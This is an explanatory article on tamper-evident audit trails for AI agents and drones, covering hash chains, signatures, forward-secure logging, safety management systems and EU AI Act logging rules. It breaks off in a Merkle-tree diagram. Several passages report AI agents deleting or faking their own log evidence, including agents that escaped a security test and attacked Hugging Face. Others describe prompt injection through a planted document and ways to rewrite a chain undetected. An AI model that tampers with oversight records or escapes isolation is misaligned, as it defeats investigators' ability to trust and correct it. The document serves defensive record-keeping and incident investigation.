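# Tamper-evident audit trails for AI-driven operations, and their use in safety management and incident reporting

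## What an audit trail is and where it sits in safety work

An audit trail is a time-ordered set of records that lets someone who was not present reconstruct and check what a system did. Banks and hospitals kept such records long before computers made decisions, mostly so that one person could check another's work. The records matter more when software is acting, because investigators cannot rely on it to explain its actions afterwards.

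An AI-driven operation is work in which the output of an AI system leads to an action, physical or digital, without a person carrying out each step. In a driverless baggage tractor at an airport, for instance, a neural network (a program that learned its behaviour from examples) searches the camera images for people, and the control software applies the brakes when the network detects one. The AI is one component of the machine and does the same narrow job many times a second. After a collision, investigators want to know which images the camera sent, what the network detected in them and whether the brakes received the command.

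In a language-model agent, the model produces text, some of which requests the use of a tool, such as a database query or a mail program. The harness, the software that runs the agent, carries out the request, returns the result to the model and repeats the process. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it should not have. They argue that in most deployed agent systems, nobody could say with confidence what happened, whether it broke the company's policy or who was responsible. Such an email rarely injures anyone, but an agent that booked aircraft maintenance would use the same process.

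Nian and colleagues also distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, and it means that someone can determine whether the system complied and who answers for it if it did not. Auditability means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to determine this. Auditing is the process of examining that evidence.

### Debugging logs, audit trails and crash recorders

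Nearly every AI system already writes logs, and programmers design most of these logs for their own use. The owner of a debugging log uses it to find out why a run failed, and may trim, reformat or delete it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) observe in *Agent Flight Recorder* that current monitoring tools for agents assume an editable log and a single party that both writes and reads it. This is sensible when everyone involved wants to find the fault, but not when the log's reader has reason to doubt its writer.

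An audit trail is a record for readers who may doubt it. It should be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes can be detected even if nothing prevents them, and it should cover people's decisions as well as software events. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, illustrate the need with an imagined health system whose AI assistant drafts visit notes and follow-up plans for doctors. Some months after launch, the patient safety office notices a cluster of late follow-ups on abnormal test results. To find out whether the assistant contributed, reviewers need to know which version was running, which settings produced the plans, how often doctors accepted drafts with few edits, and who approved the wider rollout. A developer's log might include the version and settings, but the approvals are probably in somebody's email.

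Ojewale and colleagues describe an audit trail that covers a model's training, approval, deployment and monitoring. Nian and colleagues note that such a trail omits the tool calls, retries and fallbacks of a running agent. Someone investigating a single accident will usually want those first.

A crash recorder differs from both in who controls it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes the aviation case: the manufacturer seals the flight recorder, it runs continuously, and an independent investigator opens it later under supervision. The crew's honesty does not come into it. By comparison, the record that an agent's own software keeps resembles a logbook that the crew write themselves. It may be careful, honest and tamper-evident, but trust in it leads back to the operator's software. A logbook does have one advantage, which is that it can hold who authorised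 an action and to what end. (The names in this field do not help. The Agent Flight Recorder is software that runs alongside the agent, so on this comparison it is closer to a well-sealed logbook than to a flight recorder.)

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function, one of two standard tools for making a record tamper-evident, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the function that Bindschaedler and colleagues use, always gives 32 bytes, whether the file is one line of text or a month of video. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file.

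*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates the use of hashes in an audit trail with an example constructed for teaching. A firm's agent emails documents to outside addresses, and the firm's policy requires a person to approve each attachment first. At 10:02:11 an employee approves sending one document to one recipient, and the approval identifies the document by its hash. At 10:02:15 the mail gateway, a server that all outgoing mail must pass through, delivers an attachment and computes its hash. The two hashes match, which shows that the file sent was the one the employee approved, without anyone having to store or read the document.

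Someone who can edit a record can usually also recompute the hash stored beside it, so the edit can go undetected. One remedy is to store the hash where the editor cannot reach it. Another is to include each record's hash in the next record, which makes a hash chain. A third is a digital signature. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software combines the private key with the record's hash to produce the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for a record, and anyone with the public key can check it.

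A valid signature on a record shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly those bytes, but not that the information in them is true. An operator who keeps the private key can also alter a record and sign it again, and the new signature will be as valid as the old one. For safety work, who holds the key probably matters more than which algorithm is used.

### Who might falsify or lose a record

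Security engineers usually start with the outside attacker. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume an intruder who takes over the computer on which the agent runs and can then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different readers. Cryptography can protect what the system recorded before the break-in, but they state that it cannot guarantee the truth of anything written afterwards. Intruders also target the raw evidence. *SherAgent* (2026), which describes a system for tracing cyberattacks, lists deliberate removal among the reasons for missing log data.

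The operator can alter a log without breaking in, because it owns the storage and often the signing key. After an accident, it also has money and reputation at stake. Most operators will presumably never rewrite a log, but a log is of little use in a dispute if only people who already trust the operator believe it.

The AI system itself also belongs on the list. An agent with access to files may be able to reach its own log. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites earlier research in which agents deleted events from their own traces on request, and did so unprompted when deletion raised their reward. A more ordinary problem is that an agent often writes the record of its own approvals, as Zhao and colleagues note, so an entry that reads "approved" may reflect only a click in the agent's chat window.

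The faulty logger is the least sinister of the four and quite possibly the most common. Some loggers lose records by design. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) lists one agent recorder that drops events when it cannot reach its collector, so that recording never stalls the agent. It also describes the decision log of OPA, a policy-checking program, which holds entries in memory and discards the oldest when it reaches its memory limit. Such designs are defensible, because a baggage tractor that froze on a taxiway whenever its logger lost the network would be a hazard.

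Other losses are accidental and go unnoticed. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, without modifying it. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Every line in the resulting file was true, but the file was incomplete.

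### Integrity and completeness

Integrity means that stored records have not changed since they were written, and completeness means that they include every relevant action. The distinction matters because hashes and signatures help against later changes to a record, but not when an action was never recorded.

A teaching case from Zhao and colleagues shows that a log whose entries are unaltered may still be incomplete. An agent's log for March lists three external emails with attachments. The log is signed, its entries form a hash chain, and every check passes. However, the mail gateway's log, which a different team exports, lists four such emails from the agent's account. The checks on the agent's log cannot reveal the fourth email because, as Theodoro notes, an entry that was never written leaves no gap in the chain. The agent may have sent the email by a route that the logger did not cover,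 the logger may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

Neither property guarantees that an entry is true, because an entry can stay unchanged for years and still describe something that never happened. Financial auditors test whether recorded events took place, which they call occurrence, separately from completeness.

The gap matters most for reassuring claims. Suppose the firm states that a person approves every external email. The statement is false if even one email certainly went out and a complete approval log holds no approval for it. But a record of a thousand approved emails does not establish the statement unless something rules out an unlogged one. Similarly, after an accident, an operator would like to say that the system did nothing else, but integrity alone cannot support that claim. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a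 non-goal of their recorder.

### The safety management system

Organisations that run dangerous equipment should review their records without waiting for an accident. The formal arrangement for this is a safety management system (SMS). One of the best documented versions comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) gives the purpose of an SMS as reducing risks before they result in accidents, and divides the system into four components.

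- **Safety policy and objectives** set out what management commits itself to and who answers for it. The manual expects an accountable executive, a single identifiable person who is responsible for how well the SMS performs.
- **Safety risk management** is the search for hazards. For each hazard, staff estimate how probable and how severe the consequences are, and then add defences.
- **Safety assurance** is the check that the defences work in practice, through measured indicators, audits and a review of changes.
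- **Safety promotion** covers training and communication, so that the people near the hazard know about it.

At the company that runs the baggage tractors, the policy would name the executive accountable for them. Risk management might identify the hazard that the network misses people in dark clothing at night, and add a lower speed limit after sunset as a defence. Assurance would then compare how often the tractors brake hard at night before and after the new limit, and promotion would tell the loaders what the tractors can and cannot detect. An audit trail contributes mostly to assurance, because it supplies the hard-braking figures. If the recorder drops entries when the network is busy, the figures will make the night shift look safer than it is.

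The law partly determines who must have an SMS. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends the requirement to certified heliports and to operators of remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally, applicable from 26 November 2026. It lets each state decide whether to extend the requirement to ground handling, which would include the tractors. When a company with an SMS hires a contractor without one, ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* places the contractor's hazards under the company's SMS. By the same reasoning, an airline that hires an AI supplier would have to treat the supplier's failures as its own hazards.

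### Four uses of a record after an event

Suppose a tractor brakes late one night and stops a metre short of a loader. The records of those seconds could serve four purposes, each with its own requirements.

Internal safety reporting is for learning. The loader or a supervisor reports an event to the company, which looks for the hazard before it injures someone. The threshold for reporting is low because near misses can reveal hazards without anyone being hurt, so the company should want many reports of them. People stop reporting if they expect punishment, which is one reason ICAO's manual has a chapter on protecting safety data and its sources. A decent debugging log may be good enough for this purpose, since everyone involved wants to find the hazard.

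Mandatory reporting is for oversight. The law lists the kinds of occurrence, from minor deviations to accidents, that an organisation must report to an authority. The authority can then check on the operator and see patterns across companies that no single company could see. Mandatory reporting also needs a rule separating it from internal reporting. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) now requires states to set out when a company with an SMS may resolve certain safety events internally, which was previously only a recommendation. The duty to report is separate from the duty to keep logs. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao and colleagues observe that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

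Independent investigation also aims at prevention, but it is done by people who belong to neither the operator nor its opponents. In aviation it follows Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, under which investigators look for causes and do not apportion blame. Investigators mainly need access to evidence, and an amendment that takes effect on 23 November 2028 will require unrestricted and immediate access to all of it, according to The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*.

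Litigation decides who is liable and who pays. It is the harshest test of a record because one side gains if the record is discredited. Bindschaedler and colleagues give the example of two organisations whose agents work together. One agent delegates a task to the other, the task causes harm, and the organisations disagree about whether anyone authorised it. Each has its own log, and neither has any reason to accept the other's. Dai and colleagues use the legal term "hearsay" for a record that only its own writer vouches for.

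## What the record of one AI action must contain

An unaltered, complete log can still be nearly useless if each entry records too little. Nian and colleagues determine what the entries need by working backward from an audit's verdict. They argue that a defensible verdict has to cover five things, so a system must meet five conditions, which they call the dimensions of auditability.

An auditor must be able to establish from the record what happened (action recoverability), in what context (lifecycle coverage), whether the system complied with policy (policy checkability), who or what was responsible (responsibility attribution) and whether the evidence is trustworthy (evidence integrity). A log entry that notes a database call but omits the query fails on action recoverability, because nobody can reconstruct the call. Lifecycle coverage matters when, for example, a policy check blocks an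 agent's email, the agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second attempt. If the log holds only the email that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way round the rules.

Nian and colleagues claim that all five conditions are necessary and that a sixth would be redundant. The exact count depends on how they define a verdict, but each condition can clearly fail while the others hold. They grade integrity from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to signed logs. The other four conditions depend largely on what the entries contain. For those contents, Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a schema of eight fields for each agent action.

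### A drone changes route

Suppose a pharmacy chain delivers by drone and lets an AI dispatcher, a language-model agent, change routes in flight. After a wind warning, the dispatcher sends drone D-17 along a river instead of its planned route. Eleven minutes later, D-17 runs low on battery and makes a forced landing in a supermarket car park. An action record of the rerouting, with the eight fields and a short header, might look like this (every detail is invented).

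| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Record 4182, written by the dispatch gateway; 14 October 2026, 16:05:09.4 UTC, clock error under 0.1 s; correlation identifier rr-0917 |
| Intent | Change route of D-17 to route file R-8, height 90 m |
| Policy evaluation | Flight rules, version 6. Landing reserve of at least 20%: allow (forecast 24%). Route passes over people: escalate to a person |
| Human approval | Duty controller Okafor, 16:05:07.1; signed approval for D-17, route file hash 7c1e…, 90 m. Prompt shown: "Reroute D-17 by river? Forecast reserve 24%" |
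| Execution | Route command sent to the flight-control service: D-17, route file hash 7c1e…, 90 m |
| Effects | Service accepted the command; active route changed from R-3 to R-8 |
| Context provenance | Wind warning, hash 52bd…; D-17 battery reading taken at 15:41; live system |
| Code provenance | Dispatcher 3.4.1, hash b903…; route tool, hash 11fa… |
| Delegation provenance | Requested by the pharmacy's scheduling agent, its record hash e09a…; authority to change routes but not destinations |

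### What each field is for

The intent field records the action the model proposed, as a tool name and arguments, but not the model's written reasoning. It is most useful to investigators when compared with the execution field. If the model proposed R-8 and the command contained R-9, the fault lies in the software between the model and the drone.

Policy evaluation records which rules the software checked, what each check returned, and which version of the rules was in force. The version matters because operators change their rules, often just after an accident. Someone who tests October's flight against December's rules may find a violation that never occurred. In this case the battery rule worked as written, but the forecast it relied on was wrong.

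The human approval field records who approved what, when, and on the basis of which prompt. The prompt may be more useful to a safety manager than the name. The prompt showed the controller a forecast reserve of 24% but not the age of the battery reading behind the forecast.

Execution is the command as the software sent it, with exact parameters. Effects are what changed as a result: a returned value, a new state or an error. Bindschaedler and colleagues want the observable outcome recorded here, not the agent's interpretation of it. Even so, the entry for D-17 shows only that the flight-control service accepted the new route. Checking whether the drone flew it requires the drone's own data.

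Context provenance records the information the AI was working from, including a hash of each retrieved document, and whether the AI was acting on a test system or a live one. An investigator of the forced landing would probably focus on this part of the record, because the battery reading was 24 minutes old when the dispatcher used it.

Code provenance identifies the software by hashes of the agent program, its tools and any add-on packages, so that engineers can rerun the same versions. The schema's list oddly omits the model. An operator who rents a model over the internet cannot hash it, but can at least record the name and version that the supplier gives. Zhao and colleagues include the model's identifier in the minimum evidence needed to show that a deployed agent is the one its maker documented.

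Delegation provenance shows who requested the action. It contains the requesting agent's identity, the hash of the matching record in that agent's log, and the scope of the authority it passed on. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed token for requests between organisations, so that the requester cannot easily deny making them later.

The record should separate context from delegation, although both concern where an action came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that authority passes from people through agents to tools, while content can come from anywhere, including a stranger's document. If somebody had planted the words "send all drones by the river" in the wind warning, they could have influenced the dispatcher even though nobody with authority had given that instruction. An investigator can spot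 this kind of attack, called prompt injection, only if the record shows both what the agent read and who was entitled to direct it.

### Order, time and links

Record 4182 carries a sequence number because timestamps alone do not establish the order of events. In the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, a single writer numbers every event, including calls that the agent made at the same time. The numbers therefore show the order in which the recorder received events, which may not be the order of cause and effect. If the dispatcher rerouted D-17 and D-22 together, records 4182 and 4183 would make it look as if one reroute had followed the other. Tagging calls issued as a group prevents this misreading.

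The time still matters when two machines are involved. The controller approved the route at 16:05:07.1 and the command went out 2.3 seconds later. The approval came first if the console and the gateway each kept time to within a tenth of a second, but if either clock could be five seconds out, nobody can check whether a rule requiring prior approval was followed. A record should therefore include an estimate of clock error as well as the time. The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging that circulates in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), similarly requires a system's technical documentation to explain and justify the accuracy and precision of its timestamps.

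A correlation identifier is a label that every system handling the same action copies into its own log. If the dispatcher, the approval server and the drone all log an action under the identifier rr-0917, an investigator can collect the three entries in seconds. Without it, the investigator has to match entries by time and content, which is manageable for one drone during a quiet period but impractical for forty.

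### When a field is missing

According to Nian and colleagues, checking a record against a policy has three possible results: comply, violate or undecidable. They prove that if a field the policy needs is missing from every step of a run that could supply it, the policy is undecidable for that run, however many other events the log holds. They admit that this is not a deep result, but it means that leaving one field out of a log's design makes every rule that needs it uncheckable for every action the system takes.

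Omitting any one of four fields from D-17's record leaves a specific question unanswerable. Without the approval field, nobody can determine whether the controller agreed to the flight over people. Without the rule version, nobody can determine whether the required reserve that day was 20%. If the time of the battery reading is missing, investigators cannot tell a careless forecast from bad luck with the wind. If the delegation field is missing, the pharmacy and the drone operator can each claim that the other ordered the change. In all four cases, the rest of the record is intact and every hash matches.

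A blank in the record does not prove a violation. Zhao and colleagues describe an email whose log entry names no approval and has no correlation identifier, while a storage migration has destroyed the approval server's log for that hour. They argue that reporting the email as unapproved would be an error, because it may have been approved even though the surviving record shows no approval. The correct finding for the email is "undecidable", with a separate finding about the lost log.

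Empty fields are easier to interpret if the record states why they are empty. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot distinguish a phase that did not occur from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. Similarly, if an action needs no approval, its approval field should say "none required".

### Approval of the exact arguments

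If D-17's approval entry read only "Okafor pressed Approve at 16:05:07", it would be the same even if the dispatcher had displayed one route and sent another, or sent the right route to the wrong drone. An approval entry therefore has to identify the arguments that determine the command's effect, which here are the drone, the route file and the height. If the entry includes the route file's hash, a later edit to R-8 would show up as a hash mismatch. A gateway can also compare the hashes before it forwards the command, which could prevent some accidents.

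Zhao and colleagues prove that without this link, the records cannot show that the operator met the policy. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action and its arguments, but for some action no record outside the operator's control shows such an approval. The person may have approved the action, or the operator's software may have written the same entry when nobody had. The records are identical in both cases, so no sound rule that reads only those records can conclude that the operator met the policy.

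In the email example, the firm's policy requires a grant, which is a permission that a separate authorisation server issues for a named recipient and attachment hash. A confirmation in the agent's chat window does not count as a grant, even if the user meant to send the email.

Zhao and colleagues accept that approving actions one at a time may invite automation bias, the habit of deferring to the machine, and answer that a single grant can cover a batch of actions. For example, a controller might approve any of three named routes for D-17, below 120 metres, until 17:00. An auditor can still check each command against those limits, but neither individual nor batch approval shows what the controller understood.

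### One encoding for every record

Comparing hashes works only if both sides hash the same bytes, and ordinary data formats do not guarantee this. In JSON, the text format that most web software uses, a program may write the height as 90 or 90.0 and put the drone before or after the route. Other programs treat these versions as equivalent, but the versions have completely different hashes. An unaltered record could then appear altered, or an approved route could appear unapproved, because two programs formatted a number differently.

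The remedy is a canonical encoding, a set of rules that permits only one byte sequence for any given content. Bindschaedler and colleagues use deterministic CBOR, a compact binary format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft log format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), keeps JSON but requires JCS, a scheme that fixes the order of the fields and the form of the numbers. Either works within one organisation, but the same record has different hashes under CBOR and JCS, so organisations that want to compare records must agree on one. A canonical encoding also doesn't specify what values mean. A height of 90 has the same hash whether the programmer meant metres or feet, so the record should include the unit too.

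### Does the structure help investigators?

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting failures in simulated runs and trying to find them. They compared lookups on the schema's fields with text search in a plain JSON log, and measured precision, the share of returned entries that are correct. In one run, a poisoned document led an agent to issue a destructive command. A text search for the safety check on that command returned 79 entries, one of them correct (a precision of 0.013). A search for the delegation behind the command returned all 13 delegation entries, one of them correct (0.077). Field lookups scored 1.0 on all five questions about that run, including these two.

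The figures probably overstate the schema's advantage. The team acknowledges that the runs were synthetic, that they wrote the queries themselves and ran them once, and that they compared the schema with plain JSON logging instead of an established audit system. The field lookup was also more specific, since it targeted one named rule while the text search matched any mention of a policy evaluation or guardrail. Searching the text for the rule's name might have done nearly as well. The delegation result is more persuasive, because finding the answer requires following a pointer from one record to another, and the plain log had no pointers.

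### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires automatic logging, is far less specific than the eight-field schema. It covers a high-risk system's whole lifetime and defines the events to log by their purpose. The logs should help to identify situations in which the system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to monitor the product after its release, and to let the organisation using it monitor its operation. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European logging standard, repeats these purposes. Article 12 lists particular items, such as the period of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. It does not mention approvals, arguments or tamper evidence.

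The requirement is also not yet in force. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. A type and model of system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a supplier could go on selling an unchanged 2027 design without ever meeting Article 12. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

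Article 12 does not apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles on either date. The laws covering these products are listed in Section B of Annex I, and little of the Act applies to Section B products beyond its classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and its closing articles, most of which amend other laws. Article 12 affects these products indirectly. When the European Commission writes detailed aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including Article 12. The 2026 regulation added this instruction to seven further articles of the EU's aviation law, and the AI Act has similar provisions for vehicles. "Take into account" is fairly weak wording, so the Commission could adopt quite different recording rules for aircraft.

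Machinery has now moved to Section B as well, but with a firmer obligation on the Commission, which must add health and safety requirements reflecting the high-risk rules to the machinery law. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and would probably cover a driverless baggage tractor.

It is harder to say whether the drone dispatcher is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A dispatcher meant only to save time has no safety purpose, but it might well qualify under the second condition if it can send a drone over a crowd based on an outdated battery reading.

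### Standards that are still drafts

Two standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the technical specification and the European standard prEN 18229-1 as the link between it and the AI Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The EU has not yet cited either one. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, sent prEN 18229-1 to its members for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. ISO/IEC 24970 is further ahead. Zhao and colleagues found it at the final-draft stage in September 2026, and CEN's planned date for the European edition is 14 June 2027.

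The draft of prEN 18229-1 defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur. This definition is particularly useful for safety work, since a brake command that never came would count as an event. The draft also requires the provider to set the level of traceability according to the hazards, for example whether the harm would be irreversible. Its use of "integrity" is easy to misread. CEN defines the term as "accuracy and completeness", so a log with integrity in that sense must also be free of gaps.

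The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 describes a log entry loosely. An entry can include a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level, and an eight-field action record would fit inside the data. The draft is stricter about the design process. Risk must determine which events the system logs, and the documentation must specify what happens when the logger fails, for instance by running out of memory. According to the introduction to the CEN edition, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

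The two IETF drafts specify records closer to the level of a single action, but they differ on what to record about its arguments. One of them, AIMS, covers the identity of AI agents and has been taken up by an IETF working group. Zhao and colleagues report that its seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but not the arguments that determine the action's effect. A minimal AIMS record would show that the dispatcher changed D-17's route, but not the new route. AIMS does require tamper-evident records, and it says that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

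Sharif's draft, an individual submission, records the arguments only as a hash, to keep personal data out of the log. The originals belong in a separate store with its own access controls. If that store is lost, an investigator can check a guess about D-17's route against the hash but cannot read the route from it.

Sharif is stricter about timing and requires a record of a refusal to exist before the refused action could have run. For high-risk systems under Annex III, every action that changes something outside the agent needs one record beforehand, with the authorisation, and another afterwards, with the outcome. Making a record beforehand addresses a weakness of the eight-field record, which covers everything from intent to effects and so cannot be complete until the action is over. If the gateway crashed just after it sent D-17 its new route, a recorder that waited for the effects might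 leave no trace of the command.

The draft's legal guidance is less reliable. The draft is dated 19 August 2026 but still says the AI Act's logging duty starts that month. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on lifecycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency.

An Internet-Draft is not binding. Its requirements apply only to software designed to follow it, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. A customer can require any of the four drafts in a contract, but should specify the version because each may still change.

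## How hash chains, Merkle trees and outside checkpoints expose changes

In a hash chain, each record stores the hash of the one before it. Sharif's draft, which encodes records with JCS, computes the stored hash for record N as follows:

prev_hash(N) = SHA-256(JCS(record N−1))

Each record contains the hash of the record before it, except the first, whose field for that hash is empty because it has no predecessor. Each record's hash therefore depends on the whole log up to that point.

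### A chain of four records

The log below is from the drone dispatcher, with invented hashes cut to four characters. The third column shows the hash stored in each record, and the fourth shows the hash computed by the verifier, the person or program that checks the log.

| Record | Contents | Stored hash of previous record | Computed hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dispatcher starts work | none | 3fa1 |
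| 2 | Reroute D-17 to R-8; battery reading from 15:41 | 3fa1 | 8c02 |
| 3 | Low-battery alert for D-17 goes to the controller | 8c02 | d57e |
| 4 | D-17 reports a forced landing | d57e | 61b9 |

The verifier hashes record 1 and compares the result with the hash stored in record 2, then does the same for each later pair.

Suppose somebody changes the time of the reading to 16:04 to make the battery forecast look less careless. Record 2 now has the hash e44d, but record 3 still holds 8c02, so the check fails at record 3. If somebody deletes record 3 instead, record 4 follows record 2. Record 4 holds d57e, but the verifier computes 8c02, so the check fails at record 4. Swapping records 2 and 3 puts record 3 after record 1. Record 3 holds 8c02, but the verifier computes 3fa1, so the check fails there, and the next two comparisons fail as well.

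A failed check shows roughly where the log changed. It does not show who changed it or what the record originally contained.

### Changes that the chain misses

Nothing follows record 4, so someone can edit or remove it and every remaining comparison will pass. The same is true if someone removes records 3 and 4 together. This weakness is a problem for safety work because the last records before an accident are often the ones someone has a reason to change.

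Sharif's draft partly addresses the gap by ending each session with a closing record, which holds the number of records and a hash computed from the rest of the chain. A missing closing record indicates that the log was cut short. But an agent that crashes doesn't write one either, so the draft has monitoring software add it afterwards. A log that someone has cut short could therefore be mistaken for one that a crash interrupted.

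An editor with access to the whole file can hide a change from a check of the chain. After changing record 2, the editor writes that record's new hash, e44d, into record 3, then computes record 3's new hash and writes it into record 4. The chain is valid again but contains a false history. At the speed of the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, about 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) per chained record, rewriting a million records would take less than a minute.

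A checkpoint exposes both kinds of change. Suppose the dispatcher sends the hash of record 4 to the aviation authority at 16:20. Engineers call this anchoring the log. The full hash is only 32 bytes, and the authority can learn nothing about the flights from it. Any later change to the four records gives a different final hash, and the operator cannot alter the authority's copy to match. The operator could still rewrite anything it logs after 16:20 without detection until it sends the next checkpoint.

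*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and chains its decisions together. Kodathala states that someone with full access could rewrite the entire database, and that only an external anchor would reveal it. In the email example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint of the agent's log, and they list this as a gap to fix. They say that even with a checkpoint, no evidence can establish an operator's claim that its log is "tamper-proof".

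Another reason to store checkpoints elsewhere is that the agents themselves may try to alter the records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped the isolation of an internal security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and they documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence. A checkpoint on a machine those agents could reach would have offered little protection.

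Brömme also notes that an anchored hash shows that a record existed in a particular form by the anchoring time, but not when it was created or whether it is true. If a compromised recorder replaces a record before hashing it, the checkpoint will protect the replacement just as it would have protected the original.

### Keyed hashes and the Schneier–Kelsey boundary

A keyed hash, which is computed from a secret key as well as the record, can also stop an editor from repairing the chain. Without the key, nobody can compute the right value for an altered record. But the recorder needs the key to write its next record, so an intruder who takes over the recorder's computer usually gets the key too.

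In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed changing the key after every record. The recorder shares a starting key, A₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere. For record number j, it then does the following (leaving out the encryption of the contents):

1. It extends the hash chain to include the new record, which gives the chain value Yⱼ.
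2. It computes a keyed hash of Yⱼ with the current key Aⱼ, and stores this as the record's tag.
3. It hashes Aⱼ, together with a fixed label, to produce the next key, Aⱼ₊₁.
4. It erases Aⱼ.

An intruder who arrives after the recorder has finished with record 100 finds only A₁₀₁. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot recover A₁₀₀ or any earlier key, and cannot make a valid tag for an altered version of record 100 or any record before it. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. The trusted computer knows A₀, so it can derive every key and check every tag. An intruder who arrives between steps 2 and 4 finds A₁₀₀ and can alter record 100 and give it a valid tag.

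Schneier and Kelsey state that their method cannot protect entries made after an attacker takes control of the recorder, because the attacker can then make it write anything. If an intruder takes over the dispatch computer at 16:10, the record of the rerouting at 16:05 can still be checked, but the record of the landing at 16:16 may be false. An investigator therefore needs to know when the intrusion began, and may have to learn that from another source.

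The method cannot prevent deletion either. An intruder can erase the whole log, and the trusted computer will detect this only when the two machines next communicate. How often they should communicate depends on how often the owner expects a break-in. Schneier and Kelsey note that the scheme would be unnecessary with a fast, reliable and permanent connection, because the recorder could send every record away as it wrote it.

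Later work found weaknesses in how programmers implemented the idea. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025; a different Zhao) point out in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that many loggers queue events before processing them. An attacker who gains full control of the machine during that delay can alter the queue, including the events that show the break-in. Their logger, Nitro, computes the tag inside the core of the operating system as each event occurs. This works if the computation finishes before the attacker can interfere, which they assume.

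They also describe a truncation attack on an earlier system that stored its tags unencrypted beside the log. An attacker could delete the latest records and replace the current tag with an old one, leaving a shorter log that passed its checks. A similar problem affected systemd, which manages most Linux computers. According to Debian's *CVE-2023-31438*, an attacker could cut short a sealed log in version 253 and then resume sealing without the integrity check showing an error. The vendor reportedly denied that this was a security vulnerability.

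### Who should hold the key

With a keyed hash, anyone who can check a tag can also forge one, because both tasks use the same key. If the aviation authority held the drone operator's key, the operator could claim that the authority had written an embarrassing record. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) object that such schemes do not allow public auditing and depend on continuous support from a trusted server. Digital signatures avoid the forgery problem because the public key can be used to check a signature but not to make one.

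Both tools protect well against an intruder but do little against an operator who is dishonest from the beginning. Forward integrity relies on the recorder erasing its old keys. An operator who kept a copy of A₀ could rewrite the log from the first record onwards, and one who holds the private signing key could sign the new version.

Moving the signing key helps to the extent that it puts the key out of reach of whoever would benefit from changing the records. Kodathala's gateway keeps its keys on a host for which the agent has no credentials. This stops the agent from forging entries, but not the people who run the gateway. In Sharif's draft, the records are signed with the agent's own key by default. For deployments with stronger identity checks, the draft recommends that a separate component write the records and sign them with its own key. Brömme suggests hardware-backed keys, or splitting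 the signing power so that several parties must cooperate to sign. Splitting it would help against a dishonest operator only if some of those parties were outside the company.

### Checking one record with a Merkle tree

A hash chain is cumbersome when someone wants to check a single record. To connect record 2 to a checkpoint taken at record one million, the verifier has to work through everything in between. A Merkle tree makes the same check with a handful of hashes. The recorder hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. For eight records, the tree looks like this:

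```
                       root
                 /             \
            A1-4                 A5-8
           /    \               /    \
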